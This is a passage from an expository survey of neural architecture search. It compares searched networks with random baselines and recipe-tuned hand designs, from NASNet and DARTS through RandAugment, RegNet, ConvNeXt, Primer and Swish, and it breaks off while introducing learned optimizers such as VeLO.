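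The length of training probably explains the discrepancy. The gap of more than a point was measured after only 20 epochs, when networks that learn quickly are ahead of slower ones that may still catch up. The controller was rewarded for this same early score, so it had learned to propose networks that learn quickly. "Slightly" was also relative to the larger gap that Zoph and Le had measured in their earlier search space. This explanation is an inference, because Zoph and colleagues don't reconcile the two statements, but later experiments show that results from short training can be very misleading.

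### Giving random search a real budget

Earlier papers had tested random search on very few architectures. The random baseline for ENAS was a single architecture, and the one for DARTS was eight architectures on Penn Treebank and 24 on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave two versions of random search about as much computation as DARTS had used, in the same search spaces.

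Random search with early stopping trains weak candidates only briefly. Every random architecture gets one epoch of training, the best quarter are trained for four times as long, and so on up to a maximum of 300 epochs. Out of 256 networks, roughly 64 would reach 4 epochs, 16 would reach 16, four would reach 64 and one would reach 256. That takes 1,024 epochs, compared with 65,536 for training all 256 networks for 256 epochs each. Li and Talwalkar used this method to evaluate more than 300 architectures on Penn Treebank and more than 700 on CIFAR-10.

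Random search with weight sharing keeps the shared weights of ENAS but chooses architectures at random instead of using a controller. It scores thousands of random architectures with those weights, then fully trains the best one from scratch. Li and Talwalkar ran this four times and kept the best network, as Liu and colleagues had done with DARTS.

| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error |
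|---|---|---|
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89% |
| ENAS, as Liu and colleagues measured it | 58.6 | 2.91% |
| Random baseline in the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |

On Penn Treebank, random search with weight sharing had the lowest perplexity in the table, but a second run with different random seeds gave 56.5, so the result is best read as a tie with DARTS. On CIFAR-10, DARTS kept a small lead, and six independent runs of the random method averaged 2.92% error. Li and Talwalkar also claimed that early stopping performs at least as well as ENAS on both benchmarks. For CIFAR-10, the claim rests on the best of ten trainings, which reached 2.85% error. The average was 3.03%, and the ENAS figures don't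 include an average for comparison.

Random search with weight sharing also had to be tuned by hand. With DARTS's settings, the networks it found averaged 3.45% error over four trials, against 2.94% for DARTS in the rerun. The average fell to 3.03% after Li and Talwalkar trained the shared weights for three times as long, enlarged the shared network and made some smaller changes. Their result therefore does not show that random search will match DARTS without such tuning.

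The two random methods used about the same computation on CIFAR-10, but the one with weight sharing did better than the one with early stopping. Weight sharing scored a candidate in about 0.8 GPU-minutes, while early stopping took 19. *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020), a survey, defends search on the ground that random search is less efficient than guided or weight-sharing methods. Li and Talwalkar's results support this claim for weight sharing, but they suggest that the gain came from scoring each candidate with less computation, and that a clever way of choosing the next candidate added little.

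On Penn Treebank, a hand-designed network still beat every searched cell in the comparison. It was built on the LSTM, a long-established recurrent cell, and reached a perplexity of 54.4 (lower is better). Li and Talwalkar's table also lists a plainer LSTM that reached 56.3, equal to the published ENAS score, when early-stopping search tuned its settings but not its architecture.

Li and Talwalkar checked whether outsiders could reproduce 12 papers on new search methods that had appeared at the main machine-learning conferences since 2018. Six came with code for the search, but none came with the random seeds, so nobody could repeat any of them exactly. The DARTS results could be reproduced approximately, as the rerun scores in the table show. For ENAS on Penn Treebank, Li and Talwalkar trained the published architecture with the published code and could not reach the reported 56.3. The ENAS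 team later released new code with reproduced figures, which Li and Talwalkar had not verified. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues had roughly matched the ENAS score, but with eight times the reported search computation.

### Measuring against the average architecture

Random search is still a search, because it tries many candidates and keeps the best. *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) compared searched architectures with a weaker baseline, the average performance of a few random architectures with no selection among them.

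They collected code for eight methods that could finish a search on CIFAR-10 in under four GPU-days. Six were DARTS or its variants, including ENAS by their classification. The other two were NSGANet, which uses evolution, and NAO, which searches with a network that translates architectures into numbers and back. They tested each method on five image datasets: CIFAR-10, the related CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and three smaller ones of sports scenes, indoor scenes and flowers.

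For each method and dataset, they drew eight architectures at random from the method's own space and trained them with the method's own recipe. They then ran the search eight times with different seeds and trained the eight results in the same way. The score is the relative improvement:

$$RI = 100\times\frac{Acc_m - Acc_r}{Acc_r}$$

Here $Acc_m$ is the average accuracy of the searched architectures and $Acc_r$ is that of the random ones. If the searched networks average 97.3% and the random ones 97.0%, the relative improvement is 0.31. Both sets use the same search space and training recipe, so the score reflects only the search method's choices.

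| Dataset | DARTS | PDARTS | NSGANet | ENAS | CNAS | MANAS | StacNAS | NAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.32 | 0.52 | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 1.37 | −3.44 | −0.89 | −0.20 | 2.87 | −0.01 |
| Sports | −0.13 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.67 | −1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.05 |
| Indoor scenes | 0.10 | 1.19 | 2.00 | 0.13 | −0.66 | 1.48 | 0.05 | −1.53 |
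| Flowers | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.47 | 0.47 | −2.48 | 0.70 | −0.16 | −0.13 |

Thirteen of the 40 entries are negative, meaning the search did worse than picking at random. The table's average is about 0.14. Only PDARTS, a refinement of DARTS that narrows the set of operations in stages, scored above zero on every dataset.

The methods looked better on CIFAR-10, where seven of the eight scores are positive, than on the other datasets, where 20 of 32 are. Yang and colleagues suspected that this was because the inventors had tuned their methods' settings on CIFAR-10. They argued that it was fair to reuse those settings on images of flowers and sports, because a method meant to replace experts should either work without retuning or count the tuning as part of its search cost. The inventors had not reported the tuning cost for any of the eight methods.

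They then tested how much the training recipe matters by training eight random architectures from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10 with different recipes. These ranged from a plain recipe to one with every trick in recent use, including cutout, AutoAugment, more channels and 1,500 epochs instead of 600. Accuracy varied by more than three percentage points between recipes, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the fullest recipe, the best of the eight random networks reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the best published result.

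When a paper introduced a new search method, search space and training recipe together, then compared its accuracy with results from older papers, most of the reported gain could have come from the recipe. On CIFAR-10, NASNet and the best hand-designed network it was compared with both used cutout, but Zoph and colleagues took the other network's score from another team's paper, and only NASNet used ScheduledDropPath.

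### How narrow the space was

Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space in full. The architectures averaged 97.03% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%.

The published DARTS error of 2.76% means an accuracy of 97.24%, which is within one standard deviation of the average for random architectures. If their accuracies follow a bell curve, nearly one random architecture in five would do at least as well.

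The set of available operations mattered little. Yang and colleagues chose a deliberately poor set, with plain filters up to eleven by eleven pixels and none of the efficient separable filters, and trained 56 random architectures built from it. Their accuracies were only 0.18 points lower. The number of cells in the stack, which people choose, had a much larger effect. The general layout of cells and connections, which Zoph and colleagues and their successors had designed by hand, seems to have contributed most to the accuracy.

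A good reply to these criticisms is that the search space is at fault, not the search, because no method can show its worth when nearly all the candidates are about equally good. In the DARTS space, the best of the 214 architectures beat the average by about half a point, so a perfect search would have gained only that much. PDARTS searched a closely related space, and its relative improvement of 0.52 on CIFAR-10 is also about half a point, so it may have achieved most of the possible gain. Relative improvement also understates gains when accuracy is already high. A rise from 97.0% to 97.3% scores only 0.31, but it removes a tenth of the errors.

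Yang and colleagues would accept much of this. They asked for more expressive spaces that can produce bad networks as well as good ones, because a restricted space keeps the search within what experts already know. But the reply does not justify the original claims. If the space was so good that searching it added little, people had made most of the discovery before the search began.

### Rankings that depend on luck

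A search can only pick the best architecture if its scores put the candidates in roughly the right order. To measure this, researchers use rank correlations such as Kendall's tau. Take two rankings of the same $n$ architectures and look at every possible pair. Let $C$ be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

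Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

Yang and colleagues trained 32 random architectures from the DARTS space twice, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.48, which means that about 367 of the 496 pairs of architectures kept their order and about 129 swapped. A network's accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and by 0.39 at most, and the differences between architectures were often no larger.

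Two full trainings of the same networks thus disagree about which is better in one pair out of four, and any score that takes less compute adds its own error to that. DARTS and ENAS search with a short stack of cells and build the final network with a taller one. Yang and colleagues trained another 32 architectures at both 8 and 20 cells and found a tau of 0.54 between the two rankings, with some architectures moving by as many as 18 places. Training for fewer epochs can distort the ranking just as much. Li and Talwalkar reran DARTS and got four networks from its four trials. The one with the lowest error after 100 epochs had the highest after 600.

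Weight sharing makes the ranking even less reliable. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) reports that rankings from shared weights are related to the true ranking but differ greatly from it. Across its experiments, the architecture ranked first by shared weights was between 15th and 19th in the true ranking. Repeated runs of the same procedure also produced different rankings. *SGAS* (2019), which proposes its own search method, describes the correlation between scores during the search and final accuracy as usually low.

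A search with a low correlation can still be useful if it discards the worst third of the candidates, even if it can't tell the best from the tenth best. But this helps little in a space where the worst network is 1.38 points behind the best.

### Harder tasks and larger datasets

The evidence so far comes mostly from small datasets and easy search spaces, and search has beaten random choice in some cases. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) concerns small networks that label every pixel of an image. It compared 20 architectures from a trained controller with 20 random ones, and the controller's scored reliably higher after both the short training used in the search and a longer one. The architectures also ranked in largely the same order after both. Spearman's correlation, another rank measure that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.73 for the controller's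 architectures and 0.90 for the random ones. Forty networks from one search is a small sample, and the longer training was itself short, but the result is evidence against the idea that search never beats chance.

Panda, Merler and colleagues (2020) did the largest test of transfer, *NASTransfer*. They ran DARTS, ENAS, NSGANet and NAO in the DARTS search space on small datasets, then trained the resulting architectures on ImageNet and on ImageNet-22K, a version with about 14 million images in some 22,000 classes. Searching directly on a dataset that size was infeasible, since they estimated that NSGANet would take about 19 years on one GPU.

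The performance of random architectures varied more as the datasets grew, so choosing a good one mattered more, but the searches did not reliably find one. Relative improvements ranged from −18.71, when DARTS moved from CIFAR-100 to ImageNet, to +6.57, when it moved from the flower photographs to ImageNet. The size of the small dataset used for the search hardly mattered. For three of the four methods, searching on the flowers gave better ImageNet networks than searching on CIFAR-100, although the flower set has fewer than 10,000 pictures.

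ENAS scored −16.26 when moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet because its network reached only 56.58% accuracy. Retrained with a different seed, the network reached 72.69%, which would raise the score to about +7.6 against the same baseline. Since changing the seed can shift accuracy by 16 points, the result is weak evidence for either side. The scores also measure relative improvement, which makes gains on hard tasks look larger. NAO's +6.44 on ImageNet-22K is a gain of about two percentage points, from roughly 29% to 30.9%, and a hand-designed network had already reached 36.9% on that dataset with a different training set-up.

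Search might also help more under a hardware limit, where many random candidates would be too slow or too inaccurate. The mobile-sized NASNet outperformed hand-designed rivals, but that comparison doesn't include random cells of the same size, so it can't show whether the lead came from the search or from the search space. The same is true of EfficientNet-B0.

Benchmarks improved in response to these problems. Yang and colleagues recommended NAS-Bench-101, a public collection of architectures whose accuracies have already been measured, which lets researchers compare search strategies using the same search space and training recipe. *Accelerating Multi-Objective Neural Architecture Search by Random-Weight Evaluation* (2021) describes most benchmarks in the NAS-Bench series as covering toy search spaces, but identifies the later NAS-Bench-301 as covering a space that real searches use.

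### Two numbers in place of a search

The same question arose over the recipe for distorting training photographs that EfficientNet was trained with. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) found the recipe by search, using a controller like NASNet's. A recipe has five parts, each with two operations, such as rotating the picture or changing its contrast. For each operation, the controller picks one of 16 types, one of 10 strengths and one of 11 probabilities of applying it. That gives (16 × 10 × 11)<sup>10</sup>, or about 2.9 × 10<sup>32</sup>, possible recipes.

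The controller tried about 15,000 candidates on each dataset. To save time, the CIFAR-10 search scored each one by training a small network on 4,000 photographs. That search took about 5,000 GPU-hours, and the ImageNet search took 15,000.

On CIFAR-10, a standard network called Wide-ResNet had an error of 2.6% with the searched recipe and an average of 3.1% with random recipes from the same space. Cubuk and colleagues considered the random recipes an appreciable improvement over basic augmentation, which gave 3.9%, but cutout alone also gave 3.1%. If the random recipes were applied on top of cutout, as the searched one was, they added nothing on average, and the half-point gain came from the search. Even so, Cubuk and colleagues named the space as their main contribution and wrote that random search or evolution could have replaced the controller.

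A year later, much of the same team replaced the search with random selection. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) kept a list of 14 operations and dropped almost everything else the controller had decided. For each photograph, the program picks $N$ operations at random, all equally likely, and applies them at one shared strength $M$. Only $N$ and $M$ need tuning, and trying a handful of values for each is enough. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) calls it the first search-free scheme in the field.

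| Task and network | Basic augmentation | AutoAugment | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 96.1% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.3% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B7 | 84.0% | 84.4% | 85.0% |
| COCO object detection, ResNet-101 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.1 |

RandAugment roughly tied with AutoAugment on small networks and beat it on the largest one. It came slightly behind on object detection, but AutoAugment had extra operations made for that task. AutoAugment's search had also used about 15,000 GPU-hours, while RandAugment was tuned by trying six settings.

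Cubuk and colleagues traced the difference on large networks to the proxy task. They trained Wide-ResNets of several sizes on CIFAR-10 at many distortion strengths and found that larger networks needed stronger distortion. So did larger training sets, which surprised them, because small datasets usually need more protection against overfitting. A recipe found with a small network and a few thousand photographs is therefore too weak for a large network and a full dataset. AutoAugment's search could not reveal this because it never trained a large network. With only two numbers to set, Cubuk and colleagues could tune on the real task.

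Search did help produce the method that replaced it. The 2019 team took the idea of a single shared strength from an earlier search, Population Based Augmentation, whose learned strengths had all followed a similar schedule during training. They also found that learning the probabilities of the 14 operations, instead of making them equal, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by another 0.1 to 0.3 points. But people had to read the searched recipes, see that most of the 30 or more settings didn't matter, and draw up a smaller space that needed almost no search.

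## What became of the machine-found architectures?

In 2020 a group at Facebook AI Research narrowed the range of network layouts by hand, much as RandAugment had narrowed the range of image distortions.

### RegNet: studying the space instead of searching it

Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Network Design Spaces*, started from a loosely constrained set of image networks with four stages each. Every stage has four free settings: the number of blocks, their width in channels, and two numbers that shape the inside of a block. That gives about 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> networks. The team drew 500 at random instead of searching for the best one. They trained each for ten epochs on ImageNet and plotted the fraction of the 500 that fell below each error level. Then they added a restriction by hand, drew 500 from the smaller space, and compared the two curves. If the curve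 got no worse, they kept the restriction.

Forcing all four stages to share the two block settings barely changed the curve and shrank the space nearly ten-thousandfold. Requiring later stages to be wider improved the curve substantially, and requiring them to have more blocks improved it further. In the 20 best remaining networks, width grew roughly linearly with depth. The team made this pattern a rule, which left six numbers to choose and about 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> networks, and called the resulting space RegNet. A random sample of about 32 of these networks is likely to include a good one.

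Training 500 small networks for ten epochs takes about as many operations as fully training ResNet-50 five times, or some 20 GPU-days on the team's hardware. NASNet's search took about 2,000 GPU-days. People did the reasoning between rounds, and they learned rules that they could apply to networks of other sizes.

To compare the architectures alone, Radosavovic and colleagues retrained the EfficientNets with the same plain recipe as their own networks. They trained for 100 epochs and used no protection against overfitting except weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero.

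| Pair | Operations per image | EfficientNet accuracy | RegNet accuracy | Time for 64 images on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 and RegNetY-400MF | 0.4 billion each | 75.1% | 74.1% | 34 and 19 ms |
| B1 and RegNetY-600MF | 0.7 and 0.6 billion | 75.9% | 75.5% | 52 and 19 ms |
| B3 and RegNetY-1.6GF | 1.8 and 1.6 billion | 77.5% | 78.0% | 114 and 39 ms |
| B4 and RegNetY-4.0GF | 4.2 and 4.0 billion | 78.8% | 79.4% | 240 and 68 ms |
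| B5 and RegNetY-8.0GF | 9.9 and 8.0 billion | 78.5% | 79.9% | 504 and 113 ms |

The searched layout was more accurate for small networks, where the search had taken place, but lost its lead as the networks grew. The plain recipe probably handicaps large EfficientNets, though, since B5 reached 83.3% with its own recipe but did worse than the smaller B4 in this comparison. The speed difference is more reliable evidence, because the time a network takes to process an image does not depend on how well it was trained.

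RegNet's gain over older hand-designed networks came from its architecture, since all the networks compared were trained the same way. At about four billion operations, a RegNet scored 78.6% and ResNet-50 scored 76.8%. ResNeXt-50, a hand-designed network that uses the same kind of block as that RegNet, scored 78.1%, so the better arrangement of blocks contributed about half a point of the gain.

### Old networks with new recipes

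Some of the people behind architecture search then tested how much the training recipe mattered. Barret Zoph, who had led NASNet, was the senior member of a Google team that returned to the 2015 ResNet design. *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) started with a 200-layer ResNet that scored 79.0% on ImageNet. Better training alone raised the score to 82.2%. Two small, well-known changes to the layout, one of them the SENet addition that EfficientNet also uses, raised it to 83.4%. Training therefore accounted for about three quarters of the gain.

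The ingredients depended on each other, so an engineer who tested each one alone would have rejected several useful ones. Training for 350 epochs instead of 90 lowered accuracy by half a point because the network overfitted. It helped only after the team added RandAugment and label smoothing, which stops the network from becoming too certain of any one label. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also lowered accuracy until the team reduced the weight decay, which brought the largest single gain, 1.5 points.

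The team also re-examined EfficientNet's compound scaling rule, whose proportions Tan and Le had tuned on their smallest network. Bello and colleagues trained ResNets of many sizes and found that the best way to enlarge a network depends on how long it trains. With ten epochs of training, adding channels worked better than adding layers. With 350 epochs, adding layers worked much better. Images larger than 320 pixels on a side brought diminishing returns, while EfficientNet-B7 uses 600. Increasing image size more slowly improved the trade-off between speed and accuracy for both ResNets and EfficientNets. The effect of training length also casts some doubt on RegNet's finding that about 20 blocks is the best depth at every size, because Radosavovic and colleagues drew it from networks trained for only 25 epochs.

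The rescaled ResNets trained 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast as EfficientNets of similar accuracy on Google's TPU chips. One matched EfficientNet-B6's 84.0% accuracy and took 1.1 seconds per training step, compared with 3.0 for B6, although it needed 1.8 times as many operations per image. Operation counts leave out the time spent moving data. EfficientNet's separable filters do little arithmetic for each value read from memory, so the chip's arithmetic units are often idle. The operation count in EfficientNet's search score was therefore a poor guide to speed on TPUs and GPUs.

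*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) raised the score of the 50-layer ResNet by changing only how it was trained. The usual reference score was 76.1%. The paper's longest recipe, 600 epochs over 4.6 days on four GPUs, reached 80.4%, and a 100-epoch version that took 15 hours reached 78.1%. Earlier published scores for the same network had ranged from 75.2% to 79.5%, a spread larger than most of the gains reported for new architectures.

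Wightman and colleagues then applied the long recipe, which they had tuned for ResNet-50, to the EfficientNets without adjusting it, so the resulting scores understate what EfficientNets can do. B2 reached 80.4%, the same as ResNet-50 and up from the 80.1% first published, while B4 fell from 82.9% to 81.6%. On a GPU, ResNet-50 labelled about 2,540 images a second and B2 about 1,790, even though B2 performs a quarter of the operations. B2 has 9 million weights to ResNet-50's 26 million, which is still an advantage on a device with little storage.

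### Transformers and the return of the hand-made network

Image networks then faced competition from the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 for language processing. Its attention layers update the representation of each word by taking a weighted average over the other words, with weights computed from the words themselves. A feedforward layer after each attention layer processes every word separately. A vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats them as words. This human-designed architecture needed very little change to work on images.

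The vision Transformer's advantage depended on scale. It has few built-in assumptions about images, but it beats standard ResNets by a wide margin when the model and dataset are both large. Bello and colleagues listed a vision Transformer at 88.6% on ImageNet and a hand-designed filter network at 89.2%, both after training on additional data. Searched networks could also use more data. An enlarged EfficientNet reached 88.4% after training on 130 million extra photographs that another network had labelled.

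The training recipe also complicated comparisons here. Wightman and colleagues tuned one recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a vision Transformer of about the same size. ResNet-50 was more accurate with the first recipe (79.9% to 79.6%), and DeiT-S was more accurate with the second (80.4% to 79.2%). Training both networks the same way therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, which is a weakness in the RegNet table above and in most tests of searched architectures against random ones.

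Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, asked how much of the Transformers' lead came from attention. They changed a ResNet-50 step by step to resemble a Swin Transformer, a popular type that limits attention to small windows, without adding attention. A modern training recipe raised the ResNet's ImageNet accuracy by 2.7 points, from 76.1% to 78.8%, and changes to the layout added another 3.2 points, bringing it to 82.0%. The Swin Transformer reached 81.3% with about the same number of operations.

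Most of the layout steps brought small gains. Redistributing blocks among the four stages added 0.6 points. Using filters that process each channel separately, together with more channels, added 1.0 but required more operations. Enlarging those filters from three by three pixels to seven by seven added 0.7, as did removing all but one of the activation functions in each block. Others had already published each of these ideas. The team's contribution was to combine them in a network called ConvNeXt, by copying decisions from Transformers and testing them one at a time.

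ConvNeXt's record against the strongest searched network is mixed. EfficientNetV2, the successor to EfficientNet, remained ahead when both trained only on standard ImageNet, scoring 85.7% with 53 billion operations to ConvNeXt's 85.5% with 101 billion. After preliminary training on ImageNet-22K, the largest ConvNeXt scored 87.8% and the largest EfficientNetV2 87.3%, but ConvNeXt used nearly twice the operations. At comparable computation, ConvNeXt led 87.5% to 87.3% in one pairing and tied at 86.8% in another, so the hand-designed and searched layouts were nearly equal. Liu, Mao and colleagues reasonably cite these results as evidence that large-scale training is important.

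### Searching for a better Transformer

In 2019 the Google researchers David So, Quoc Le and Chen Liang applied the kind of evolutionary search that had produced AmoebaNet to the Transformer. They widened NASNet's search space so that it could include the Transformer, and started the evolution from copies of the original. The resulting Evolved Transformer kept attention and added convolutions, filters that combine each word with its neighbours. They claimed that it translated better than the original Transformer at the same size.

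Two years later, So, Mańke and colleagues (2021), in *Primer*, searched over programs assembled from primitive operations, which allowed smaller and stranger changes than choosing from a menu of layers. Primer needed less than half of the Transformer's computation to reach the same quality on the language task used in the search, and its designers reported equally large gains with other code, datasets and training set-ups. They then removed the changes one by one in two separate codebases to see which ones mattered. Two held up best:

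- **Squared ReLU.** ReLU, the standard activation function, passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Primer squares the result, so 3 becomes 9 and −3 still becomes 0.
- **A small convolution inside attention.** After the network computes the values that attention compares, a filter mixes each word's values with those of its neighbours, one channel at a time.

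*Primer: Searching for Efficient Transformers for Language Modeling* recommended that others start with Primer-EZ, a Transformer that adds only squared ReLU activations and a depthwise convolution after each query, key and value projection. So practitioners didn't need the full program the search had found, and people had to pick out the useful part.

### Forty modifications in one codebase

By 2021 researchers had proposed many improvements to the Transformer, but the most widely used language models had adopted few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, built more than 40 variants in one Google codebase. They kept the training settings fixed and held either the number of weights or the number of operations roughly constant. They trained each variant on a large collection of web text and then on language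 understanding, summarisation and question answering. Separately, they trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German.

Most of the changes did not help. Those that did were mainly small changes such as a new activation function, changes that added weights or slowed the network, and changes that had originated in the same codebase. The Evolved Transformer had a loss of 1.863 on held-out web text, against 1.838 for the ordinary Transformer (lower is better). In translation, the task it was developed for, it scored 26.58 BLEU to the Transformer's 26.62. It scored higher on the language-understanding tests (73.7 against 71.7) but much lower on summarisation (10.8 against 17.8). It performed about 11% fewer operations but completed about 12% fewer training steps per second, so the operation count was again a poor guide to speed.

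One objection is that a new design may need its own training settings. Narang and colleagues tested this on the Universal Transformer variant by trying 25 configurations. Only two improved on the first attempt, and neither matched the ordinary Transformer. They also argued that a useful modification should not need delicate tuning. That standard is reasonable for practitioners but hard to meet for a design that a search has fitted to one set-up. Errors in their own implementations could also explain the results. They wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed that the code was correct.

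Their study appeared before Primer. Tencent researchers later tested squared ReLU, one of Primer's two main changes, on larger models. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 newer changes with a baseline of 1.2 billion weights, scoring each on 12 language benchmarks. Squared ReLU raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 48.8%. Three trainings of the baseline with different random seeds ranged from 48.2% to 48.5%, so the gain is only a little larger than chance variation, and it fails the strictest correction for testing 19 changes at once. At three billion weights, squared ReLU beat the baseline by 0.9 points, but Zhao and colleagues trained that baseline only once. All seven promising changes that finished training beat it by at least 0.9 points, which could mean the baseline run was unlucky.

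These equal-budget comparisons didn't include Primer's attention change, and they don't directly test the claim that Primer halves computation. Still, a change that doubled efficiency on its own would probably have produced a larger and clearer gain than half a point.

### Swish, a part that lasted

The machine-found part with the longest career is a single curve. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, used automated search to look for a replacement for ReLU and settled on a function that they called Swish:

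$$f(x)=x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(\beta x),\qquad \text{sigmoid}(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, an input of 2 gives 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 and an input of −5 gives −5 × 0.007 = −0.03, so Swish behaves like a smoothed ReLU. Small negative inputs partly get through, so an input of −1 gives −0.27. Ramachandran and colleagues replaced ReLU with Swish in existing networks without changing anything else and reported consistent improvements. EfficientNet also used Swish.

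The survey *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) calls Swish the first activation function found by automated search, but credits the version with $\beta = 1$, the form that networks mostly use, to earlier work by Elfwing and colleagues.

Its place in language models came through another human idea, the gated linear unit. An ordinary feedforward layer computes one set of values and applies an activation function to them. A gated layer computes two sets, applies the function to one, and multiplies the two together. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, tried different functions in the gate, and the version with Swish is called SwiGLU:

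$$\text{SwiGLU}(x)=F_1(x)\odot \text{Swish}(F_2(x))$$

$F_1$ and $F_2$ are two learned linear maps, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. If $F_1$ gives 3 and $F_2$ gives 2, the output is 3 × 1.76 ≈ 5.3. If $F_2$ gives −5 instead, the output is about −0.1 and the gate is nearly closed.

Narang and colleagues tested the pieces separately, so we can estimate how much Swish contributes. The early loss is the average of five runs an eighth of the way through training, and the final loss comes from one full run.

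| Feedforward layer | Early loss | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no gate | 2.182 | 1.838 |
| Swish, no gate | 2.186 | 1.847 |
| Gate with no activation function | 2.149 | 1.798 |
| Gate with ReLU | 2.145 | 1.803 |
| Gate with GELU (GeGLU) | 2.130 | 1.792 |
| Gate with Swish (SwiGLU) | 2.127 | 1.789 |

Without a gate, Swish did no better than ReLU. The gate alone produced about 60% of SwiGLU's gain early in training and about 80% at the end. GELU, a similar smooth curve proposed in 2016, did as well as Swish within the noise. Zhao and colleagues found the same in a model with 1.2 billion weights, where replacing SwiGLU with GeGLU changed average accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Their baseline, modelled on Meta's Llama 2, uses SwiGLU, which they describe as part of the community's standard design. Swish has lasted because it fits into any network with one line of code, but models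 that use it would perform almost identically with a hand-made curve instead.

### Where search still earns its keep

Architecture search has held on better in models for phones and other constrained devices. The RegNet comparison suggested this, since EfficientNet-B0 beat its rival by a full point at 400 million operations but larger EfficientNets lost the accuracy advantage. The search behind Google's MobileNetV3 (2019), like MnasNet's, included phone latency in each candidate's score. Engineers then redesigned some of the slowest layers by hand and replaced Swish with a faster approximation, because Swish's sigmoid is slow on phone chips.

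Speed on a given chip is a much easier target than general accuracy. Wightman and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 100 times with the same recipe, changing only the seed, and its accuracy ranged from 79.5% to 80.0%, so a search has to train each candidate many times to detect a gain of a tenth of a point. A program can time a candidate on the chip in seconds, without training it. In the RegNet table, the fastest and slowest networks at similar accuracy differ in speed by a factor of three or four, which is large enough to detect in a single measurement.

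Nvidia's Puzzle method (2024) applies the same logic to language models. It starts from a finished model and looks for versions of its layers that need less computation, for example with less attention or a narrower feedforward part. It trains each replacement to imitate the original layer's output, estimates how much quality the model loses when only that layer changes, and measures the time and memory saved on the target chip. An optimiser then picks the combination with the smallest estimated quality loss that fits the time and memory limits. Nvidia used the method to cut Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 down to a Nemotron model with 51 billion weights.

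A model with 80 layers and ten options for each has 10<sup>80</sup> possible combinations, but the method has to score only 800 replacements because it assumes that the losses from separate layers roughly add up. That assumption can fail when two altered layers interact, so the engineers still have to test the assembled model and train it further to recover quality. They know in advance what the result should do, since the original model supplies the correct output for every layer.

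Liquid AI, which builds small language models for phones and laptops, also measured candidates on target devices when it chose the layout of its LFM2 models (2025). Both companies searched for designs that fit a fixed memory or time budget on known hardware, and engineers could test the result on that hardware.

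## How does a learned optimizer work, and how good was VeLO?

Architecture search lasted longest where a program could measure exactly what engineers wanted, such as a network's speed on a phone. A better optimizer would be more widely useful than a good layout for recognising photographs, because it would cut the compute needed to train nearly every network, including the thousands that a search trains and throws away. In 2016 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues revived the 1990s search for learned update rules, this time using a small neural network as the rule. Google's VeLO (2022), short for versatile learned optimizer, was the largest attempt up to that time to make this approach work on any network a user might have.

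### Two loops and a single weight

Learning an optimizer is a nested problem, as architecture search is. The inner loop is ordinary training with the update rule for a fixed number of steps. The outer loop, called meta-training, trains the rule. It takes the final loss of an inner run, adjusts the numbers inside the rule to make that loss lower, and starts another inner run:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-U(g_t;\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(w_N)$$

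On the left, $U$ is the update rule, $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$, and $\theta$ now stands for the numbers inside the rule. On the right, $\ell(w_N)$ is the loss after the last of $N$ inner steps, and $\beta$ is the outer loop's step size. Stochastic gradient descent is the special case $U=\eta g$, where $\theta$ is the learning rate $\eta$. In VeLO, $U$ is a neural network.

A network with a single weight shows both what meta-training can do and how it fails. Suppose the loss is $h w^2/2$, which has its minimum at $w=0$ and is steeper for larger $h$. The gradient is $hw$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta h$, and $N$ steps multiply it by $(1-\eta h)^N$.

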